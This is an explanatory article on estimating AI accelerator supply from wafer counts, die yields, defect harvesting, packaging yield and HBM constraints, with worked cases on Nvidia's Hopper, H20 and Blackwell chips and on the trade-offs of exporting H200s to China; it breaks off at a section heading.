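# Estimating AI accelerator supply from wafers and dies when partly defective dies are sold

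## How a wafer becomes a number of accelerators

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Nvidia leads the market with the H100 and its successors, Google designs its own TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line. The number of accelerators in the world and their total computing power limit how much AI research and deployment can happen. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so analysts infer the number of accelerators from revenue, memory purchases, the capacity of packaging plants, or the number of silicon wafers a factory processes.

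A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in advanced factories. It doesn't yield a fixed number of accelerators. Some of the chips on it are perfect, some have a flaw that the maker can isolate by switching off a unit, and some are scrap. For a chip as large as the H100, an analyst who counts only the perfect ones can get half the true number. Whether this error affects the final estimate depends on the estimate's starting point.

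### From blank wafer to shipped package

A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. The factory, or fab, builds the same rectangular circuit many times across the wafer in stacked, patterned layers. Each rectangle is a die. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, owns the fabs that make dies for Nvidia and Google. Some wafers are lost whole during production, through mishandling or a skipped process step. Leachman (2014) separates this loss from the loss of individual dies on surviving wafers in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of university course notes.

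While the dies are still on the wafer, test machines touch each one with fine probes, run signals through it and record which parts respond correctly. The maker then sorts the dies into bins, which are grades based on working units, speed or power draw. Chipmakers have long sold imperfect dies. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) recounts that Intel launched the two-core Core Duo in 2006 and, when one core was faulty, disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo. (Cerebras makes a wafer-sized AI chip and competes with Nvidia, so its claims about Nvidia's chips may be biased.) A die sold with its defective or surplus units switched off is called a harvested die.

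Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, define yield as the fraction of manufactured chips that can be sold. They propose extending harvesting from whole cores to individual processing elements. In their simulations, neural networks lost less than 1% of their accuracy when 5% of an accelerator's processing elements were faulty, so they propose selling such chips in a lower bin. Harvesting is harder on some designs, such as Google's TPU, which uses a systolic array, a grid of elements that pass data along in lock-step. Sadi and Guin note that removing a single element from such a grid takes more elaborate techniques than removing an independent one.

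A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go to packaging. An accelerator needs very fast memory close to its compute dies, so stacks of memory dies, called HBM (high-bandwidth memory), sit beside them. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, joins the compute dies and HBM on a shared layer of wiring called an interposer. Each finished package counts as one accelerator. If a package fails its final tests, its dies and memory are usually scrapped with it.

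CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers, which causes much confusion. These are interposer wafers, which hold no compute dies until the packaging line places them there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Applying a die-yield formula to that figure gives a meaningless result.

These steps take long enough to affect quarterly figures. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with a range of eight to fourteen, so it assigns roughly 77% of a quarter's logic consumption to the quarter before. Because this lag begins with a finished wafer, an estimate that begins from wafer starts has to add the time in the fab and subtract the wafers lost there.

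### How many dies fit

Candidate dies are all the whole dies that fit on a wafer, including defective ones. The simplest estimate of their number divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The GH100, the die inside the H100, has an area of 814 mm² (NVIDIA, 2022). A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which gives about 87 dies.

That count includes fragments. Rectangles do not tile a circle, and those that hang over the rim are useless. A common correction subtracts them:

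candidate dies = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, which roughly counts the dies that straddle the edge. For the GH100, the second term is about 23, and it lowers the estimate from 87 dies to 63. Using the first term alone would therefore overstate the supply by more than a third. For a 100 mm² die, it would overstate the supply by only about 10%, because small dies fit the wafer's curved edge better. The error is especially large for accelerators because their dies are among the largest made.

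Even 63 is an approximation, because the exact count depends on the shape of the die, the width of the saw lanes and how close to the rim the fab can print usable dies. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and proportions, and gives coefficients that make the formulas fit better. Epoch AI allows for 3 mm of unusable edge, which lowers the formula's result to 60. Cerebras counts 72 for an H100-sized die, which is a fifth more than 60, and neither figure accounts for defects.

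### Perfect dies and sellable dies

Defects are particles, shorts, scratches and other physical faults that stop a circuit from working. The simplest yield model treats them as rain falling on the wafer at a known average density D, in defects per square centimetre. A die of area A then collects AD defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular number k:

P(k) = (AD)^k × exp(−AD) / k!

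Setting k to zero gives the full-die yield, the share of candidate dies on which every unit works:

full-die yield = exp(−AD)

This assumes that defects occur independently and at the same density everywhere. Using it as the product's yield also assumes that a single defect ruins the die.

A hypothetical wafer holds 63 candidate dies of 814 mm² each and has 0.1 defects per square centimetre. This density is realistic. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported TSMC's own figure of 0.10 to 0.11 for its 5 nm process in 2020, and the H100 is made on a process in that family. Each die covers 8.14 cm², so it has 0.814 defects on average. The full-die yield is exp(−0.814), or 44%, so about 28 of the 63 candidates have no defects.

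Nvidia does not need perfect ones. The GH100 has 144 identical compute units (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors), and the main version of the H100 has 132 of them enabled. Twelve can be dead on arrival without the customer noticing. Suppose that 90% of the die's area belongs to units that Nvidia can switch off, and that it accepts up to two defects as long as both fall there. A defect anywhere in the other 10% is fatal. The sellable yield is then the chance of no fatal defect multiplied by the chance of at most two repairable ones:

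sellable yield = exp(−0.0814) × exp(−0.7326) × (1 + 0.7326 + 0.7326²/2) ≈ 89%

The hypothetical wafer therefore yields about 56 sellable dies, of which 28 have no defects, about 20 have one isolated defect, and 7 or 8 have two. About 7 more dies are scrapped. All 56 sellable dies ship with 132 of their 144 units enabled, so the defect-free dies have twelve working units disabled to match the rest. Together, the 56 dies have as much compute as about 51 full dies (56 × 132/144).

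Switching off units reduces compute by 8%, while using the full-die yield instead of the sellable yield halves the estimated number of accelerators. The choice of yield therefore matters more, although people who worry about harvesting tend to focus on the missing units, which the specification sheet already shows.

The number of sellable dies in the example depends much more on the assumed repairable share of the area than on the assumed limit of two defects. That limit is cautious, given twelve spare units, but if Nvidia accepted any number of repairable defects, the count would rise only from 56 to 58. Cerebras points out that caches, memory controllers and on-chip wiring may take up as much as half of a large die. Designers can make those parts fault-tolerant too, using a different method for each. If they did not, and only 50% of the area were repairable, the same wafer would give about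 42 sellable dies.

Defect density matters less than one might expect when partly defective dies are sold. The table shows the same hypothetical wafer at half and double the defect density.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies | Sellable dies | Sellable ÷ perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 44 | 3.5 |

A fourfold rise in defect density cuts the number of perfect dies by 70% and the number of sellable dies by about 27%. An analyst who knows the harvesting rules well can therefore estimate supply fairly well from a rough defect density, but an accurate defect density does not make up for poor knowledge of the harvesting rules. The choice between the yield of perfect dies and the yield of sellable dies matters most for processes with the highest defect densities.

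Real defects also cluster. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes the plain Poisson model as badly pessimistic for large chips, and Leachman gives the reason: when defects bunch together on some dies, they leave others clean. He finds the Poisson formula accurate for dies up to about a quarter of a square centimetre, and the GH100 is more than thirty times that size. The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, also adopts:

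full-die yield = (1 + AD/c)^(−c)

The cluster parameter c measures how evenly the defects are spread. As c increases, the formula approaches the Poisson model, while a c of 1 means heavy clustering. The hypothetical wafer yields about 30 perfect dies at c = 5 and about 35 at c = 1.

Clustering reduces the number of sellable dies, even though it increases the number of perfect ones. With c = 1 and the same harvesting rule, sellable dies fall from 56 to 54, because some dies now have more defects than the rule tolerates. Cerebras also notes that a cluster of defects can overwhelm a fault-tolerant chip. The clustering correction, which looks so important in the yield literature, changes the count of perfect dies by 7 but the count of dies Nvidia can sell by only 2.

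Some dies are lost to systematic faults rather than random defects. Films come out too thick near the wafer's edge, or a machine drifts out of adjustment and damages the same region of wafer after wafer. Leachman analyzes a map averaged over 755 wafers, on which 43% of dies worked, and attributes that result to a random-defect yield of about 52% multiplied by a systematic yield of about 83%. Harvesting may not rescue a die with a systematic fault, since a bad film or a misaligned layer can spoil every unit at once. The 89% in the example excludes systematic losses, so it is best read as a figure for a mature, well-run process.

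Outsiders can't easily check how far off a yield estimate might be. Sadi and Guin call yield data a well-guarded trade secret, and TSMC occasionally discloses defect density but not the yield of any customer's chip. *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that the company showed its newest process with a lower defect density than three earlier ones had at the same stage of development. That comparison is more useful for estimating trends in yield than its level. Epoch AI uses die yields of 50% to 85% at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. It defines yield as the share of dies that pass testing, so these are sellable yields.

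Units are also worth checking. WikiChip, a reference site for chip engineers, gives an example with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 360 mm² die and a yield of 84%. The Poisson formula gives a yield of 17% at that density, and about 84% only if the density is 0.05 defects per square centimetre.

### The whole conversion in one line

With the die count and the sellable yield in hand, the rest is bookkeeping:

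packages = wafers × candidate dies × sellable yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Epoch AI puts it at 95% to 99% for the established version of CoWoS, which Nvidia used for the H100 generation. Few packages fail, but each failure is expensive because it destroys dies and memory that had already passed their tests.

Dividing the number of good dies by the number per package works only if the maker tests the dies before assembling them. Two untested dies, each with an 89% chance of being good, would both be good only 79% of the time, and a package with one bad die would waste the good one. This is partly why *Chiplet Actuary* warns that multiplying yields together works for a single-die chip but not for a package with several dies.

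There is also a ceiling. A package needs compute dies, HBM and a place on the packaging line, and whichever is scarcest sets the output:

packages = packaging yield × the smallest of
- sellable dies ÷ dies per package
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package
- CoWoS wafers × packages per CoWoS wafer

Suppose a company has 1,000 of the wafers described above, puts one die in each package and loses 3% of packages. Its 56,000 sellable dies become about 54,000 accelerators. If it can buy only 200,000 stacks of HBM, and each package needs five, as an H100 does, it can build 40,000 packages, of which 38,800 work. The company stores the other 16,000 dies in a die bank, a stockpile of unpackaged dies. An analyst would estimate the same number of accelerators with a sellable yield of 89% or 70%, because memory limits output in both cases. Sellable yield changes the estimate only below about 63%, where there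 are too few dies to use all the memory.

The industry has looked more like the second case than the first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, about 87% of its CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM market by value. The tightest constraint shifted from CoWoS to HBM. The four took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, after which TSMC's expansion eased the shortage. By the last quarter of 2025 they were taking 97% of HBM. Counting wafers would therefore have meant counting these designers' least scarce input in this period. The shares come from a model with its own yield assumptions, but even if Epoch AI had overstated die yields by a factor of two, the logic share would still be only about 20%.

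Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so converting a number of packages into an amount of compute requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on specifications rather than measured performance, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy.

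The H100's rated performance is for a die with 132 units enabled, so it already accounts for the disabled ones. The 56 sellable dies on the hypothetical wafer therefore count as 56 H100e if none are lost in packaging. Multiplying 56 by 132/144 gives about 51, the equivalent number of full 144-unit dies. Using that figure as the H100e count is an easy mistake that subtracts the disabled units twice.

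### Running the conversion forwards and backwards

So far the equation has been used forwards, from wafers to accelerators. Analysts do this when they know something about a factory's output but little about sales. Estimates for Huawei, for example, rely on reported yields at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Any error in yield then becomes an error in the estimated number of accelerators. With ample memory and packaging, the 1,000 hypothetical wafers give 54,000 accelerators at the sellable yield and 27,000 at the full-die yield, and the H100e total also halves.

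The equation can also run backwards. Epoch AI starts from the number of accelerators sold, which for Nvidia it derives from revenue, product mix and prices, and divides:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Dies per wafer" here already accounts for the number of dies in each accelerator. If 54,000 accelerators were sold, the sellable yield implies 1,000 wafers and the full-die yield implies 2,000. Using the wrong yield leaves the accelerator count unchanged but makes the wafer count wrong by a factor of two, and the error carries into anything computed from it, such as the cost of the silicon or a designer's share of TSMC's capacity. Such questions are the reason for estimating wafers from sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the part of the supply chain limiting production cannot be identified from counts of finished chips.

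Estimates based on sales can also depend slightly on die yield. Sales figures miss accelerators that a company has built but not yet sold, and Epoch AI estimates those for Nvidia by dividing the value of its inventory by the cost of making each chip, which rises as die yield falls. The effect is modest because the die is a small part of that cost. At Epoch AI's price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, a die from the hypothetical wafer costs about $310 if 56 are sellable and about $625 if only 28 are. Epoch AI puts the full manufacturing cost of an H200, which combines the H100's die with more memory, at $3,480. Halving the assumed die yield would add roughly $310 to that cost and reduce the estimated number of unsold chips by about 8%, whereas it would halve the number of chips in a forward estimate.

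## Nvidia Hopper: one die sold as several products

Nvidia began shipping its Hopper generation of accelerators in late 2022. Hopper is the easiest real case for the conversion because each accelerator contains one compute die, the GH100, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a rough total for sales outside China. The conversion is still difficult because Nvidia sells the same die in products whose ratings differ by almost a factor of seven.

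### What Nvidia makes from a GH100

A complete GH100 has 144 compute units, 60 MB of shared cache and connections for six HBM stacks. The main H100, the SXM version for large AI servers, uses 132 of the compute units, 50 MB of the cache and five of the connections. The H100 PCIe, which plugs into an ordinary server, uses 114 compute units. These counts, from NVIDIA's own account of the architecture, suggest that harvesting extends beyond the compute units. A die with one dead memory connection, or a flaw in a sixth of its cache, can probably still become an H100.

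The H200 followed in 2024. Its extra memory comes in six stacks of a newer type, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that argues for strict controls on chip exports. The H200 needs all six memory connections, so its requirements for a die are slightly stricter than the H100's.

Nvidia made two more versions because of US export rules. It sold the H800, a slightly modified H100, to Chinese customers until the US government banned those sales in October 2023. The H20 replaced it in February 2024. Nvidia never published how many units the H20 has, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 78, taken from an entry in Geekbench, a public database of test results. The evidence for the H800 is even weaker. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of slides on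 a personal website, lists 132 units.

| Product | Units enabled (of 144) | HBM stacks | Dense 8-bit rating (trillion operations per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 132 | 5 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 5 | 1,513 | 0.76 |
| H200 SXM | 132 | 6 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 78 | 6 | 296 | 0.15 |

The H100 ratings are dense rates, which are half the figures in Nvidia's datasheet. The datasheet lists peak rates "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the speed by skipping multiplications when a network's numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. The H200's unit count is inferred from its rating, which matches the H100's, and the H20's six memory stacks are inferred from its 96 GB of memory, assuming 16 GB per stack as in the H100.

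Comparing a rating that includes sparsity with one that doesn't can easily cause a factor-of-two error. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200 at 13 times the H20, which is 3,958 divided by 296. The larger number includes sparsity and the smaller one almost certainly doesn't. The ratio between dense ratings is 6.7. Nvidia's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) rates the H100 NVL as a pair of accelerators, so anyone who reads that figure as one chip's performance doubles it.

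The H20 has 59% of the H100's units but only 15% of its 8-bit rating, a drop too large to come from missing units alone. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 keeps about 66% of the H100's rate, roughly in line with its unit count. Nvidia must therefore have separately slowed the matrix arithmetic, which AI depends on and the export rules limit. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, describe the H20 as exactly at the legal limits for peak performance and performance density. An analyst who scaled the H100's 8-bit rating by enabled units would overstate the H20's fourfold.

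### From revenue to units

Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales starts with the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports for data-center "compute", which excludes networking equipment. This revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year, $102.3 billion the year after, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters to October 2025. A little of it comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99%.

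Epoch AI next divides each quarter's revenue among products. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, so Epoch AI relies on executives' remarks on earnings calls, for example that A100 sales are declining or that the newer Blackwell generation has reached nearly 70% of compute revenue. It assigns about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and H200 together, and about 13% of revenue from February 2024 to April 2025 to the H20. It rounds the share of the L40, a lesser data-center chip of the same period, down to zero, so the L40's revenue is counted under the other products.

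Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so Epoch AI sets a price range for each year from press reports and analysts' estimates. For the H100 and H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. One estimate is that an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its eight chips alone, and some of that difference is counted as compute revenue.

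Finally, the model divides each product's revenue by its price. For the H20, revenue is 13% of $102.3 billion, or $13.3 billion, which gives 1.1 million chips at Epoch AI's average 2024 price of about $12,200. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* reports analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s in 2024, worth more than $12 billion. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because Epoch AI used the same estimate when it chose the price.

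### Checking the model against Nvidia's own total

In October 2025 Huang said in Washington that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs in the product's "entire life", excluding China, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives the revenue as $100 billion between 2023 and 2025, but misprints the number of GPUs as four billion. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s over the same period, about 8% more than Huang's figure.

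The 8% error makes this method, which is built on press reports and hints, look more accurate than it is, because two larger discrepancies partly cancel. Epoch AI's revenue shares imply about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, 26% above Huang's figure. Its average price is close to $30,000, while Huang's two numbers imply $25,000. Because the revenue and the price are both too high, dividing one by the other gives about the right number of chips. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would have meant about 5 million chips.

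The test also isn't independent. Epoch AI says it raised its 2024 and 2025 prices partly in light of Huang's disclosure. Reports from those years had put the H100 in the low to mid $20,000s, and a model that relied only on them would have overshot by perhaps a quarter. That error is a better guide to how the method performs when no executive has disclosed the figure.

Epoch AI does not settle what explains the $26 billion gap. Some of it may come from rounding, since Huang's figures of "4 million" and "$100 billion" are both round numbers. Server components and software could account for more of it. The L40 probably explains little, since one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023.

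Grouping the H100 with the H200 doesn't distort an estimate of arithmetic performance, because their main versions have the same rating, but it hides how much memory they contain. Four million H100s would need 20 million HBM stacks, while four million H200s would need 24 million and hold 76% more memory in total. Checking the sales estimate against HBM production therefore requires knowing the mix, which Nvidia has never published.

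The product mix also affects a legal limit on exports. In January 2026 the US government allowed H200 exports to China of up to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates this limit at about 787,500, using Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million and assuming that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those went to US sites. If H200s were 40% of the total, the limit would be about 645,000, and at 60% it would be about 970,000.

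Giving every unit the SXM rating inflates the total somewhat. The H100 PCIe counts for 0.76 H100e, and the H200 NVL, the card version of the H200, for about 0.84 on NVIDIA's figures. If a tenth of the 4 million units were H100 PCIe cards, the SXM rating would overstate their combined performance by a little over 2%, and if a quarter were, by about 6%. Giving the H20 the same rating would cause a much larger error, but Epoch AI counts it separately.

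### How many wafers did 4 million Hoppers take?

Die yield, which the calculation has not used so far, is needed to estimate how much silicon those sales used. With a packaging yield of 97%, 4 million working accelerators require about 4.12 million dies. The hypothetical wafer from the previous section gives 56 sellable dies, so Nvidia would have needed about 74,000 wafers. The same wafer has just under 28 perfect dies, so Nvidia would have needed about 148,000 wafers if it could sell only perfect dies.

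Epoch AI's general range for die yield on advanced processes, 50% to 85%, leaves similar uncertainty. At 60 candidate dies per wafer, it gives 81,000 to 137,000 wafers.

TSMC's total output is too large to rule out either end of this range. From TSMC's revenue, Epoch AI estimates that the company shipped about 1.5 million wafers in 2024 alone from its 5 nm family of processes, which includes Hopper's. Either figure for Hopper, spread over three years, is a small fraction of that. Cost doesn't narrow the range either. At $17,500 a wafer, the silicon comes to $1.3 billion or $2.6 billion, against $100 billion in sales, so an outsider could be wrong about Hopper's yield by a factor of two and find nothing in Nvidia's published accounts that would reveal the error.

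### Did rejected dies supply the H20?

The H20 is a GH100 with almost half of the die disabled, so it seems an obvious use for dies that fail the H100's tests. If Nvidia made H20s from those dies, they added to the world's supply of accelerators without using extra wafers. If Nvidia instead disabled parts of good dies, each H20 replaced a potential H100.

Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and was left with a large stock when the US government blocked sales in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but recorded $4.5 billion, having saved about $1 billion by reusing materials. Epoch AI estimates the stock at 600,000 to 700,000 chips by dividing only a $1.9 billion inventory write-down by the cost of making an H20. Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), a Reuters story, gives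 the same range, citing two unnamed sources. Dividing the whole $4.5 billion by the same unit cost would give about 1.5 million chips, but the rest of the charge presumably covers purchases that Nvidia had committed to and then cancelled.

Together that makes 1.6 to 1.7 million H20s, not counting those sold in early 2025. Too few dies fail the H100 grade to have supplied that many. On the hypothetical wafer, about 7 of the 63 candidate dies fail it. About 5 of the 7 have a defect in a part that Nvidia can't switch off, which would ruin an H20 as well. Only about 2 fail because they have three or more defects in units that Nvidia can switch off, and so could become H20s. The 74,000 wafers needed for Huang's 4 million Hoppers would yield some 160,000 such dies, a tenth of the H20 total. Even if every reject worked, there would be only about 530,000.

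If Nvidia accepts more than the example's two defects in an H100, even fewer dies are left for the H20. Under the two-defect rule, rejects could supply 1.6 million chips only if the defect density were roughly 0.26 per square centimetre, about two and a half times what TSMC reported for its 5 nm process in 2020.

In some respects the H20 has stricter die requirements than the H100. Wccftech lists the H20's cache as the full 60 MB, and its memory implies six working connections. If those specifications are right, a die with a damaged cache or memory connection could be sold as an H100 but not as an H20.

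The best counterargument is that some dies have 132 working units but run too slowly, or draw too much power, to meet the H100's specification. Defect-density formulas don't include these dies, and there could be many of them. The H20's power limit is 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100 SXM, so Nvidia might be able to sell some of them as H20s. The H100 PCIe, which has fewer units and a lower power limit than the SXM, would have competed for the same dies.

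Nvidia's dealings with TSMC suggest that it had dies made specifically for the H20. Tom's Hardware reports that after the ban Nvidia gave up TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H20. When sales looked possible again in July 2025, Nvidia ordered 300,000 more, and Huang had said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was still completing H200s in large numbers that summer. A chip made from their defective dies should not have needed so long to restart, although memory and packaging could explain part of the delay.

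So most H20s probably used dies that could have become H100s, with rejects as a minor supplement. Nvidia doesn't publish the GH100 test results that would settle the question by showing how many dies fail each grade and why. A breakdown of the $1 billion in reused materials would also help, because any unpackaged dies in it that later went into H200s were not rejects. Finished chips were different, since Huang said, according to Fortune, that the written-off inventory could not be "sold or repurposed".

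Whether H20s were made from rejected dies affects the wafer count more than the accelerator count. At the hypothetical wafer's sellable yield, 1.65 million H20s need about 30,000 dedicated wafers, and Epoch AI's model counts wafers for them as it does for any other chip. If rejected dies had supplied all the H20s, those 30,000 wafers would not have been made.

Even if the die had been free, Nvidia would have saved only about $310 on an H20, which cost it around $2,900 to make. The chip also needed CoWoS packaging, and Patel and colleagues pushed back their forecast of when CoWoS capacity would catch up with demand when they learned of it. Nvidia finished most of the stranded H20s between January and April 2025, so they went through packaging when AI chips were taking nearly all of TSMC's capacity. Each took a packaging slot and six HBM stacks, one more than an H100 needs. IFP argued before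 the ban that every slot given to an H20 could have gone to an H100 or a newer chip. That argument applies to packaging and memory wherever the die came from.

### H200s for China and the B200s they displace

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had largely moved on to its next generation, Blackwell, whose standard chip is the B200. Outside China, quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory, which Huang's sales total would not have included. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, and Nvidia made about 250,000 more by early March.

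IFP asked how much supply American buyers lost to the new production. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of HBM, a stack of eight memory dies, and Nvidia decides which product gets each stack. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight. If memory suppliers can't make more stacks, each H200 displaces 6/8, or 0.75, of a B200, so 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s.

The loss in computing power is greater than the loss in chips suggests, because the B200 is faster. Its dense 8-bit rating is about 4,500 trillion operations per second:

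compute lost ÷ compute gained = (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

For every unit of computing power that China gains, other buyers lose 1.7 units. At that ratio, the 250,000 H200s made in early 2026 mean about 190,000 fewer B200s.

Die yield doesn't affect this calculation, because a finished H200 holds six memory stacks no matter how many dies Nvidia scrapped. Packaging yield has a small effect, because a failed package wastes its memory. Epoch AI assumes that packaging fails more often for Blackwell than for Hopper. If 97% of H200 packages and 92% of B200 packages worked, the ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 1.6.

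A different bottleneck would change the result much more. IFP calls its figures maximum trade-offs because they assume that HBM supply cannot grow. It also believes that wafers and packaging were short in 2026. If wafers alone set the limit, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, because a B200 contains two dies, each about as large as a GH100. The loss would then be about 1.1 to 1. Yield would still mostly cancel out, because the dies are similar in size and come from closely related processes.

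In March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin uses a newer type of HBM, so Nvidia could not have reused the H200's memory stacks for it. The move is good evidence for IFP's general argument that H200s compete with newer chips for manufacturing capacity, but it doesn't confirm IFP's specific rate of 0.75 B200s per H200. That rate also doesn't apply to the 700,000 H200s already in stock, because their memory had been used before the export rule existed. Selling those chips to China reduces American supply only if American customers would have bought them at the same price, reportedly about $27,000 each.

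## Nvidia Blackwell: two dies in each accelerator

Blackwell replaced Hopper as Nvidia's main product during 2025. The B200 began shipping in late 2024, and the B300, an upgrade with 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB, followed in mid-2025. Both join two compute dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, which customers use as a single accelerator. The number of good dies must therefore be halved to estimate the number of accelerators, but Nvidia has published a sales total that counts each die as a GPU. A widely repeated forecast of Nvidia's wafer use appears to count packaging wafers, although the press described them as the silicon wafers that dies are cut from.

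### Twenty-six accelerators from a wafer

Each die covers about 850 mm², close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia therefore needed a second die to fit much more silicon into an accelerator. A wafer holds about 60 candidate dies of this size. With the defect density and harvesting rule from the hypothetical Hopper wafer, 88% of them are sellable. That gives 53 dies, enough for 26 accelerators.

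According to Epoch AI, wafer testing comes before packaging, so an analyst should apply the 88% yield once to the dies and not square it for each pair. The real yield may be lower. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts it at "likely 60 to 80%", which would give 18 to 24 accelerators per wafer.

A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e largely because it contains more silicon, so a Blackwell wafer holds little more computing power than a Hopper wafer. The 26 B200s from a Blackwell wafer come to 59 H100e before packaging, compared with 56 for a Hopper wafer. If 92% of Blackwell packages and 97% of Hopper packages work, each wafer yields about 54 H100e.

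A packaging failure now costs more because it destroys two tested dies and eight HBM stacks. If 8% of packages fail, every 1,000 attempts waste 160 dies and 640 stacks. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the memory costs $2,900, packaging costs $1,100, and the compute dies account for less than 15% of the total. A failed package therefore wastes up to $5,000, mostly in memory.

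Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's packaging process that connects the dies through small silicon bridges. Hopper's version, CoWoS-S, uses one continuous silicon interposer. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L started with lower yields, a mask change fixed the problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025. Epoch AI's model still assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L than the 95% to 99% it assumes for CoWoS-S. Packaging yield affects more of the supply chain than die yield does, because a lower packaging yield raises the number of dies, HBM stacks and packaging slots needed for each working accelerator, whereas a lower die yield raises only the number of logic wafers.

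### How many units to switch off

Disabling fewer compute units makes each accelerator faster but disqualifies more dies. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical 850 mm² die with 80 compute units. It uses the earlier defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre and assumes each repairable defect disables exactly one unit. The last column gives the total compute of the sellable dies, expressed as the equivalent number of dies with all 80 units working.

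| Units disabled per die | Sellable yield | Sellable dies per wafer | Compute per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 75% | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 88% | 53 | 51 |
| 3 | 91% | 55 | 53 |
| 6 | 92% | 55 | 51 |

The first two spare units double the number of sellable dies. Spares beyond the third add almost no sellable dies, because most of the dies still scrapped have a defect in a part that Nvidia can't switch off. Compute per wafer barely changes between two and six disabled units, so a company could choose any number in that range for other reasons, such as power consumption.

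Extra spare units are useful when a process has more defects. At twice the defect density, a wafer yields 41 sellable dies if the product has two disabled units per die, and 51 if it has six. A maker might therefore disable many units in a new product and fewer in its successor, once defects have become rarer. In this example, moving from six disabled units at the higher defect density to two at the lower one would increase the number of sellable dies per wafer only from 51 to 53.

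Using two dies may also let Nvidia pair a die that has more defects with one that has fewer. Suppose a product allows two disabled units per package, split between the dies in any way. A die with two bad units can then be paired with a perfect die, and the wafer yields 26 packages. If each die may have only one disabled unit, the wafer yields 22. This works only if the accelerator can tolerate two dies with different numbers of working units.

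### Six million GPUs or three million

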